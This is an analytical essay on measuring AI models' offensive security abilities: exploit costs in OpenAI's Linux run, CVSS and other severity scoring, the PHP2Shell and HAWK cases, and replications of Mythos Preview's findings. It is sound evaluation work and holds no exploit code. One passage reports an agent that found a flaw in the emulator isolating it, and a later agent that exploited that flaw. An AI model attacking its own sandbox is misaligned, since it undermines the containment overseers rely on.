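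OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run at $1.2 million in model usage. The search did not cover the whole kernel. As OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) explains, AI agents first picked out the code most likely to contain vulnerabilities, about 2.8 million lines or 7% of the total. Later stages wrote test programs to weed out false candidates, developed exploits and drafted patches. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives most of the counts below, and OpenNET the last one:

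| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 |
| Reproduced in isolated virtual machines | 1,724 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Root exploits that also worked in a hardened setup | 21 |

The agents chose the most promising 7%, so 948 can't be scaled up to an estimate of 13,500 exploitable flaws in the whole kernel. Removing duplicates cut the count from 1,169 to 948, which shows why it matters whether a count includes them. The 1,724 may still include duplicates, so 948 out of 1,724 is a doubtful success rate.

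Counts like these also need a check that the flaw is in the intended target. OpenNET describes one agent that was trying to exploit the Linux kernel and kept crashing the emulator that isolated the test. Impressively, the agent worked out that the emulator had a flaw and reported it, and a later agent wrote an exploit for that flaw instead of one in Linux.

### What $1,279 buys

Radar Digital reports an average of $1,279 per exploitable flaw, which covers every stage from discovery to the patch and includes the candidates that came to nothing, so it is a much better figure than the cost of a lucky run. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 exploits had cost $513,690, or about $3,090 each. OpenAI therefore spent about 2.4 times as much in October and got about 2.4 times as many exploits per dollar, which together explain the nearly sixfold increase. At October's average cost, the new model would have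 found about 400 exploits for July's money, so "more than five times as many" may overstate how much better it is at a fixed budget. The true number would probably be higher than 400, because later flaws are probably harder to find than earlier ones. The October run also searched a kernel with three more months of fixes, so the two models weren't searching quite the same code.

OpenNET notes that hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this type, 16 to 55 times the model's average cost per exploit. These prizes roughly indicate an exploit's value but are a poor measure of what it costs a skilled person to write one. They would presumably fall quickly if 948 exploits came on the market at once.

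The defences matter more than the average suggests. OpenAI tested on a standard Linux distribution with its usual protections on, which reasonably resembles many real servers. Google's kernelCTF contest uses a stricter setup that exposes less of the kernel to attack. In that setup, 21 of the root exploits worked. Dividing the whole cost of the run by 21 gives about $58,000 each, 45 times as much as before. That overestimates what an attacker would pay, since OpenAI wasn't searching only for flaws that work in the contest's setup. Finding 21 is also startling, because contestants had demonstrated only 26 such exploits there in all of 2026.

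None of these prices includes human labor. OpenNET reports that a human checked every exploit and patch at the end. If each check took four hours (again an invented figure), checking all 948 would take about 3,800 hours, or two years of work for one person. The model's part was much quicker. *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες* (Amprazis, 2026) gives 30 hours for the scan, and Radar Digital gives ten days for the run and the analysis together. By the end of those ten days, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the kernel, 43 more had patches on the way, and 299 were under public discussion. Linux developers did some of this work independently.

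An attacker can skip nearly all the checking, because a script can easily test for root access and there is no need to remove duplicates, write patches or persuade a maintainer. A defender has to deal with all 948 exploits, but for many purposes an attacker needs only one and can stop searching once it turns up.

### A working definition of "at scale"

A result is reproducible at scale if people of a stated kind can keep adding successes against new targets by spending more money, at a price below what each success is worth to them, without needing more skilled people at the same rate. To judge that, an evaluator needs four figures:

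1. The success rate per target, on a sample chosen by a rule fixed beforehand, with its interval and the number of attempts allowed.
2. The cost per success, counting failed runs and the labour of checking.
3. The range of targets: how many there were, what they were drawn from, and which defences were on.
4. The hours of skilled human work per success.

Thirty targets is a sensible minimum. Even then, fifteen successes give a confidence interval of 31% to 69%, which is barely narrow enough to distinguish "often" from "rarely".

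The nephew's forty programs pass easily, since each cost $40 and took one sentence of typing. AISI's Zero Energy result has an excellent success rate, but it can't pass because it covers only one network. The OpenBSD search comes closer, since spending more would plausibly produce more findings. But the flaw that made it famous is a single success whose cost is known only to within a factor of about 200, and there is no sign that the method would find an equally serious flaw in another operating system.

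OpenAI's Linux run is the strongest case. It has hundreds of distinct flaws, a full cost figure, realistic defences and a pipeline that needs no person until the final review. Its main weakness is that all the flaws are in one piece of software, although Linux runs on an enormous number of machines. Bot Mutiny also reports 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. This is some evidence that the capability is not limited to Linux, but OpenAI described supporting evidence and tests for those flaws, not finished exploits.

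The verdict still depends on who is looking for the flaws. For OpenAI and the defenders it approves, finding root flaws in ordinary Linux systems is now reproducible at scale. Criminals can't do this yet because OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Cyber, but that could change between March and June 2027 if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, the lag AISI has found. Exploits for hardened systems, at $58,000 each, would still be too expensive for most criminals but cheap for a government.

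## Confirm a software flaw and rate its severity

A low price per exploit matters only if the flaws are real and worth exploiting. GPT-6 Cyber's exploits cost $1,279 each, which would be expensive if maintainers rejected the underlying flaws and very cheap if even one exploit gave access to most of the world's web servers. Someone therefore has to confirm each flaw and rate its severity, sometimes while the finder is already publicising it.

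### From a report to an accepted flaw

The most basic evidence of a flaw is a test case that makes the program fail on every run. For memory errors, maintainers often use a sanitizer build, a version of the program with extra checks that stops when it misuses memory and reports where. A crash that appears once in twenty runs may still come from a real flaw, but confirming that a fix has worked is much harder.

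Maintainers then check that a corrected program no longer fails. CyberGym's graders can do this easily because its flaws all have patches. A zero-day has no patch, so the maintainer writes a candidate fix and runs the test again. If the failure disappears, the fix has probably dealt with the cause, but the test checks only one way of triggering the flaw. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes in October 2026 for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. A month later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that could lead to the same kind of attack.

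Maintainers may treat a known flaw more urgently once someone shows what an attacker can do with it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one PHP2Shell flaw in 2024. The team suspected it might be exploitable but found no concrete way to exploit it. Work on a fix stalled repeatedly, partly for that reason and partly because every proposed fix risked breaking something else. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an attacker with no account could run code on a server through this flaw. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and fixing it became the security staff's top priority.

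The last step is for the maintainer to accept the report. Between July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because duplicates can describe real flaws, but they show why evaluators should count accepted flaws instead of reports. AI tools help the team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision.

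Companies that search their own code also have to check the flaws that models report. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the models' findings were false positives, although the rate fell as the company taught the models about its environment. If all 75 are confirmed bugs, staff also had to rule out about 32 other findings. Cisco got better results by telling models to make checkable claims and then check them than by telling them to be more careful.

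### How CVSS turns a flaw into a number

Once maintainers have confirmed a flaw, they usually rate its severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

In CVSS version 3.1, the rater answers eight questions. Four are about how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what account privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. One is about scope, meaning whether the damage spreads beyond the component with the flaw. The other three are about how badly the attack harms confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data changes) and availability (the system stops working). Each answer except scope has a fixed numerical value.

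Here are the answers for two flaws, one that gives a remote stranger total control and one that leaks a little information to someone already using the machine:

| Question | Remote and total | Value | Local and slight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 | Local | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 | High | 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 | Low | 0.62 |
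| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged | – | Unchanged | – |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 | Low | 0.22 |
| Integrity (I) | High | 0.56 | None | 0 |
| Availability (A) | High | 0.56 | None | 0 |

When the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

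If the impact is zero, so is the score. For the remote flaw:

- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Base score = 9.76, which rounds up to **9.8** (critical)

For the local flaw:

- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 1 × 1) = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.05
- Base score = 2.46, which rounds up to **2.5** (low)

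When the scope changes, the calculation uses a different impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08. Only flaws with a changed scope can reach 10.0, because the maximum is 9.8 when the scope is unchanged.

The base score does not reflect how important the data is to the organisation running the software. In the library example, the maintainer rated the leak of booking titles low, but its base score is 4.3, or medium, because any member can exploit it easily over the internet. CVSS has optional environmental metrics that adjust for this. If the library marks confidentiality as unimportant for bookings, the score falls to 3.6. If the same mistake let any patient of a clinic read everyone's medical records, the base score would be 6.5, rising to 8.3 if the clinic marked confidentiality as very important. Few published scores include this adjustment, because only the organisation running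 the software can make it.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in 2023. This version removed the scope metric, which raters had applied inconsistently. Raters now score harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately. The new version also splits the old attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers defences the attacker must defeat, such as randomised memory layout, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that must already exist on the target.

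Version 4.0 also drops the simple formula. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, and experts ranked the groups by severity. A calculator looks up the score for a flaw's group and adjusts it according to where the flaw falls within the group. Fewer people can now check a score by hand, and scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. The remote flaw that scores 9.8 in version 3.1 scores 9.3 in version 4.0 if it harms no other system.

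PHP scored the PHP2Shell flaw 9.2 in its own notice, while outsiders, including the security firm watchTowr, scored it 10.0 (Daubois, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, 2026). PHP's figure uses CVSS 4.0 (OffSeq, *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). In both CVSS 3.1 and 4.0, a 10.0 requires serious harm beyond the vulnerable system. The flaw Daubois describes gives an attacker the privileges of the web server's account, so 9.2 seems closer to the rules. Both scores are critical and meant that people should patch immediately, so the dispute mattered very little.

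### How likely is an attack?

A CVSS base score measures how severe an attack's effects could be and how hard the attack is to carry out, but not how likely anyone is to try it. An organisation that fixes flaws strictly in order of score may spend a week on a flaw rated 9.8 that no criminal ever uses while attackers get in through one rated 6.5. Three other tools help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

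The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on past attacks, and FIRST updates the estimates daily. Each estimate covers exploitation anywhere, not at a particular company. Low probabilities also add up across many flaws. If a company has 200 unfixed flaws, each with an independent 0.5% probability, the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them somewhere in those 30 days is 63%. EPSS could underestimate the probability for new flaws if AI lets attackers write exploits faster than they did in its training data.

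The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, and sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix them. A listing is better evidence of exploitation than a forecast, but it comes later. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit the two PHP2Shell flaws began on 17 October. CISA added both flaws to the catalogue on 26 October and gave agencies three days to fix them, according to *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026). A listing does not prove that a break-in succeeded, because CISA also counts attempted attacks as exploitation. The PHP entries did not name any victims or describe the evidence.

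Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, produces a decision instead of a score. CISA's version asks four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there a public demonstration?
2. Could an attacker automate the attack?
3. Would the attacker gain partial or total control?
4. How much does the affected system matter to the organisation's mission and to public well-being?

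The answers lead to one of four decisions: Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend (fix sooner than usual) or Act (fix as soon as possible, with senior managers involved). For example, if a hospital's public booking site runs on PHP and attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, the decision would be Attend before any exploitation. It becomes Act once attacks begin, even though the CVSS base score is the same.

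The answers also depend on where the software runs. Many routers and storage devices contain PHP, but Sanabria advised putting internet-facing websites first and treating these devices as low risk as long as they were not exposed to untrusted networks. Two organisations can therefore be right to make opposite decisions about the same critical flaw.

### Where ratings go wrong

Finders usually gain from a high rating. Bug-bounty programmes pay more for severe flaws, and a company that sells an AI model gets better publicity when the model finds one. The software's vendor has the opposite incentive, since a critical flaw alarms customers and forces engineers to drop other work. A high rating from the vendor is therefore stronger evidence of severity than the same rating from the finder.

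Models can misjudge severity too. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at assessing severity, but according to Axios, the testing company XBOW found that it sometimes overstated the practical significance of its findings. A maintainer therefore shouldn't copy the model's rating into an advisory.

Protections around the flaw may stop an exploit that works in a test. Irregular's browser exploit needed the sandbox turned off, and only 21 of GPT-6 Cyber's Linux root exploits worked in a hardened setup. Some flaws can also be exploited only with unusual settings. Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reports that PHP's maintainers learned of a third, related flaw in October but left the fix for a routine release because the flaw required "a very unlikely combination" of settings. That was sensible if the combination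 is as rare as they thought.

Ratings can also be too low because CVSS scores are usually for one flaw at a time. Imagine a web application with two bugs:

| | What it allows | Base score (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bug A | A stranger can, with difficulty, read a few lines of an internal log | 3.7 (low) |
| Bug B | An administrator can save a file in the wrong folder | 2.7 (low) |
| A then B | A stranger takes over the server | 8.1 (high) |

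The log sometimes contains an administrator's login token, and the server runs any file in that folder. Neither rater knew about the other bug, so each rating looked reasonable. The combined attack is as hard to start as an attack using bug A alone, and its impact is total. Once someone notices such a chain, CVSS guidance lets a rater score it as a single attack.

Models are starting to notice when minor bugs can be combined into an attack. The chains that Mythos Preview built for Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks helped the two companies decide which low-severity bugs to fix, according to Epoch AI. A backlog of 1,000 minor bugs contains 499,500 possible pairs, far more than any security team will examine. Most pairs are harmless, but a team can no longer assume that an attacker won't look through them. Companies that routinely leave low-rated bugs unfixed probably need to change that policy,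 at least for programs that strangers can reach.

### Mozilla's ratings of the Firefox flaws

Mozilla gave a high severity rating to the 81 new Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found. This is better evidence than a rating by OpenAI would have been, because Mozilla makes the browser, knows the code and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its flaws. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Mozilla's engineers evidence, reproducible tests and proposed fixes. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to OpenAI, Mozilla began adding fixes to Firefox soon afterwards. So the flaws went through most of the confirmation steps, short of a finished exploit.

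Mozilla uses its own severity scale (low, moderate, high and critical), so "high" is the second-highest rating and doesn't necessarily mean a CVSS score between 7.0 and 8.9. The number 81 isn't enough to calculate the model's accuracy, which also depends on how many reports Mozilla rejected or rated lower.

GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known issues were more severe than people had thought, by adding evidence of what an attacker could do with each one. If an organisation has a large backlog of old, low-priority bugs, having a model re-examine them may reveal serious problems with little effort, since the bugs have already been found. Attackers could do the same if the backlog is public.

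### HAWK had no users

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

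Halving a scheme's key strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of steps in an attack from about 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. A large computing operation can carry out 2⁶⁴ steps.

HAWK's designers accepted the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real messages at risk. CVSS rates flaws in actual products, and EPSS and CISA's catalogue cover only flaws with CVE entries. Under SSVC, an organisation would have had nothing to fix. The finding therefore has little or no severity by these measures. The same attack could have been an emergency if the model had found it ten years after governments and banks had adopted HAWK.

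### PHP2Shell had users everywhere

PHP2Shell is nearly the reverse case. The flaws were critical, they affected extremely common software, and attackers could exploit them without an account. News of them leaked on 20 October, so PHP released the fixes early, on 21 October. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

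The expected wave of break-ins had not happened by late October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* quotes Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, who distinguished three things people were confusing: many attempts, an exploit that works on a specific server, and mass exploitation across many configurations.

By the morning of 26 October, a Dutch research lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests attempting the exploit, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. There was also good evidence that exploits worked, because attackers ran 35 commands on decoy servers set up by Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity. Karimi warned that the setup favoured the attack, so the result doesn't measure how often it would work elsewhere. Nobody had reported mass exploitation.

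Evidence of actual victims was weaker. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks' research team first linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. According to Constantin, the Israeli security company Dream said that attackers had used a chain of flaws to take full control of 25 servers, some of them linked to the US government. Dream sells security to governments, so its account needs independent confirmation. Even if it is correct, the campaign was serious but reached only a tiny fraction of the machines that run PHP.

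Two weeks without mass break-ins does not show whether the critical rating exaggerated the danger, because a severe rating makes people patch, and patching prevents attacks. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) attributes the lack of mass break-ins to the flaws being hard to exploit and to large hosting companies having received fixes before the public announcement. The difficulty of exploiting the flaws is some evidence that people overestimated the immediate risk, but the early fixes are evidence that the warning worked.

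The danger had not passed either. Calderone said that Trail of Bits, which was auditing PHP, had described its unreleased exploit as working against ordinary production servers. If so, criminals may eventually build one too. In early December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the flaw had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". On the evidence from October, the severity rating was right, but the predictions of immediate mass exploitation, which were never part of the CVSS score, were wrong.

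### What severity reveals about the model

CVSS does not measure how hard a flaw was to find. The default password on the library's server could score 9.8, even though a free scanner would have found it. HAWK had no score, but breaking it is much better evidence of an unusual ability, because experts had spent two years looking for weaknesses and missed this one. A human researcher worked with the model, so not all of the credit belongs to Mythos Preview.

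PHP2Shell is harder to interpret because Calif and OpenAI worked out how to exploit a problem after PHP's own developer had seen the first signs of it two years earlier. This is good evidence that AI-assisted researchers can demonstrate impact where maintainers could not, but weaker evidence that they can discover flaws. The severity score of 9.2 would be the same if a person had done all the work.

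A low rating is also a poor measure of a model's capability. Mythos Preview's single low-severity finding in curl may mean only that little was left to find there. High ratings are more informative when maintainers assign them and experts have already searched the software thoroughly, since people tend to look for the worst flaws first. The 81 Firefox flaws meet both conditions.

Counting severe flaws across many organisations can reduce the reliance on single cases. Epoch AI counted high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. The counts exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to selected companies. Some of the increase must come from more intensive searching, because Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in model usage for the search.

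Severity helps an evaluator estimate how much damage attackers could do with the same model. A model that cheaply finds critical flaws in unpatched systems is dangerous even if those flaws are easy to find. To judge the model's skill, an evaluator instead needs to know how thoroughly people had already searched the code, what hints and human help the model received, and what the search cost.

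## Check whether other models find the same flaw

Evaluators can judge how much skill a finding took by giving the same code to other models. If a cheap model also finds the flaw, the finding is weak evidence that the new model is unusually capable, however severe the flaw. In April 2026, several companies tried this with the flaws Anthropic had used to introduce Claude Mythos Preview. They reached conflicting conclusions, mostly because they gave the models different amounts of help.

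### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and over 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software first. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

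Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, set out the technical evidence. They reported zero-days in every major operating system and browser, and working exploits for many of them, usually with no human help after the first prompt. Three of their examples became famous:

- **FreeBSD:** a 17-year-old flaw in this operating system's file-sharing server, which copied data from the network into a fixed space without checking that it fitted. Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger full control of the machine.
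- **OpenBSD:** the 27-year-old crash flaw that turned up in a search costing just under $20,000. It depends on two conditions that seem to exclude each other, and both hold only when a very large number wraps round to a negative one.
- **Firefox:** Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits from flaws that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts.

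Outsiders could check very little of this, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed and Anthropic was withholding the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so it could later prove what it had known in April. It also hired contractors to review 198 of the reports, and their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases. That is decent evidence that many of the flaws were real, but the review did not test whether an older model could have found them. Sceptics had to work with the few flaws that were already public.

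### AISLE's test with small models

AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers think they can do without Anthropic's model. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the flawed FreeBSD function and gave it to eight small or cheap models, along with some context about where the data came from. Each model got a single request and no tools.

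All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recovered the whole chain of reasoning and proposed essentially the right fix. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Fort graded the other six between B+ and F. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort calls this pattern a "jagged frontier" because the best model for one task may do poorly on another. He concludes that a company's real advantage is the system it builds around a model.

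Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which defences were missing. Their answers were sensible, but nobody turned them into code and ran it, and none of the models proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to fit its exploit into the available space. Fort said the experiments did not show that open models could find and weaponise the flaw by themselves.

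Coverage often left out that caveat. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published anecdotes with smaller, cheaper models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, notes that Bruce Schneier, who runs the blog, apparently also advises AISLE. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* made a stronger claim than the article's text, which acknowledged that the replications did not cast doubt on the model's overall performance.

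### Vidoc's replication

Vidoc Security, which also sells AI security tools, left more of the work to the models. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the researchers chose a file known to contain a flaw. The model under test divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each chunk and could read any other file in the project. The FreeBSD file became 42 chunks. Vidoc used two public models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in a free coding agent called opencode, and gave each model three attempts per flaw:

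| Flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, file sharing | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan, checking certificates | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, network connections | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, decoding video | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL, checking certificates | Partial | Partial |

A result counted as partial if it gave a useful lead but did not identify the actual flaw. In the closest wolfSSL run, for example, the model found the right code and a missing check, but not the missing check that caused the flaw.

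Opus 4.6's three successes on OpenBSD are the most impressive result in either replication, because the flaw is subtle and the model was already on sale when Anthropic made its announcement. Scanning a file never cost more than $30. But Vidoc did not try to write exploits. It also didn't report how many false reports came from the other chunks, so a maintainer can't tell how much work it would take to pick out the real finding.

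### What happens when nobody points at the function

The strongest objection to both replications is that the researchers had shown the models where to look. AISLE even gave a hint in its OpenBSD prompt by asking the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap round. Mythos Preview also worked on one file at a time, but it had ranked the files itself by how likely they were to contain a flaw, and its prompt essentially asked it to find a vulnerability in the program.

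Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, measured how much it helps to point a model to the flawed function. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it ran each of five models eight times per flaw with the whole file, then eight times with only the flawed function. In the 80 whole-file runs, a model named the right function as its main finding three times, never with a complete explanation. Given only the function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 gave a complete explanation in one run and most of one in the other seven.

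Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw every time in Vidoc's test and never in Semgrep's whole-file test. The most likely reason is that Vidoc's software made the model go through the file piece by piece, while Semgrep used a simple prompt. Vidoc and Semgrep may also have graded differently. If the software is the reason, the difference supports Fort's view that the system matters a great deal.

Semgrep's result doesn't show that older models would have failed if Anthropic had used them, either. Zero successes in eight runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 37%. If Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 5% of whole-file runs, it would have about a two-in-three chance of failing eight times in a row, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a few hundred runs.

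### Most of the models also reported the flaw after the fix

Soon after AISLE published its results, a reader named Chase Brower gave the corrected FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model in the test. It still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran seven models on both versions of the code, aiming for three runs of each:

| Model | Found the flaw in the old code | Accepted the fixed code as safe |
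|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

A program that always printed "vulnerable" would also have scored eight out of eight on AISLE's original test. The six models with a full set of runs gave false alarms on the fixed code 12 times out of 18. If a model always flags flawed code but also flags sound code two thirds of the time, its warning raises the odds of a real flaw by a factor of only 1.5.

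GPT-OSS-120b answered correctly all three times, which counts in AISLE's favour. But with only three answers, its true accuracy could be as low as 29%.

### Five flaws in ten thousand functions

False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 5 are flawed, and a model flags all 5 along with 20% of the sound ones. The maintainer then gets 1,999 false reports and 5 true ones. A report opened at random has about a 1 in 400 chance of describing a real flaw, and reading them all at 15 minutes each would take about 500 hours.

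The same model would look excellent in a test with 5 flawed functions and 5 sound ones, because it would flag all 5 flawed ones and, on average, one of the sound ones.

More checks can solve the problem only if they make different mistakes. In that case, if each check wrongly passes 20% of the remaining false reports, a second check leaves about 400, a third leaves 80 and a fourth leaves 16. But a model often repeats its mistake when asked again. Three of AISLE's models were wrong about the patched FreeBSD code every time. The most common mistake was treating a length as possibly negative, although the program stores it in a format that has no negative values.

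Running a test case that triggers the flaw is a more useful check. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company's early experiments with AI code audits produced too many false positives to be practical. The audits became practical once Mozilla used agents that write and run test cases, because a nonexistent flaw doesn't crash the browser.

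### AISLE's answer

Fort replied that the false alarms were "exactly why the scaffold and triage layer are essential". This is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The original test measured small models by themselves, while Fort's reply is about whether they can do the job inside a good system.

AISLE then built such a system, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. The scanner has a cheap model summarise each file, look for flaws in it and then review its own findings sceptically over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the code. The scanner never runs the program. AISLE tested six models on the full FreeBSD file of 1,653 lines, without telling them which function contained the flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the fixed version in 1 of 18. When GPT-OSS-20b worked alone, it had raised a false alarm on the fixed function every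 time. Inside the scanner, it raised none in three runs on the fixed version and found the real flaw in two of three runs on the flawed version.

Those figures count only reports of this flaw and exclude any other false alarms in the same file. AISLE's larger trial gives a better idea of the noise. It ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, over the whole FreeBSD kernel of about 35,000 files, and hundreds of findings remained after the review. Fort's team looked closely at the top 30 to 40. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a 26-year-old memory flaw that the security team was still investigating. AISLE's model usage for that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in total.

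This is much better evidence than the original test, because nobody told the model where to look and the flaws were new. But AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way. AISLE later reported that its own product and Anthropic had each earned three FreeBSD security advisories in the same release cycle, but said it was not claiming to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

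In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher, clearbluejar, then ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Both models seemed to miss the famous flaw at first. On repeat runs, Gemma 4 31B spotted it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it through the review stage 11 times out of 14.

The false positives persisted on repeat runs. Gemma's first scan had produced 30 findings, only one of which was a real defect, and it was not the famous flaw. The researcher added a stage that checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which cut the 30 findings to 5. When given the famous flaw, the new stage kept it in all five runs. This is a large improvement for a small change, but the researcher designed the stage after reading those 30 findings, so it also needs to be tested on new code.

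### Equal recognition can hide a 450-fold gap

Recognising a flaw is one stage of an attack. To get a working exploit, a model must also look in the right place, confirm that the flaw is real and write the exploit. If each rate is the chance of success given that the earlier stages went well, the overall chance is the product of the rates. Here are invented figures for a strong model and a cheap one:

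| Stage | Strong model | Cheap model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks in the right place | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Recognises the flaw | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Confirms that it is real | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Writes a working exploit | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 |
| All four | 0.2565 | 0.00057 | 450 |

A test that gives a model the right function and has it identify the flaw measures only the second row, where the two models are equal. Yet the strong model produces an exploit in about one attempt in 4, and the cheap one in about one in 1,750. The same caution applies when an AI developer says that other models can find a flaw too, as Anthropic did in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

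Defenders can often stop after the third stage, because they can fix a confirmed flaw without writing an exploit. The gap for them is 15-fold. This explains part of the disagreement, since AISLE was mostly writing about defence and Anthropic was worried about attackers.

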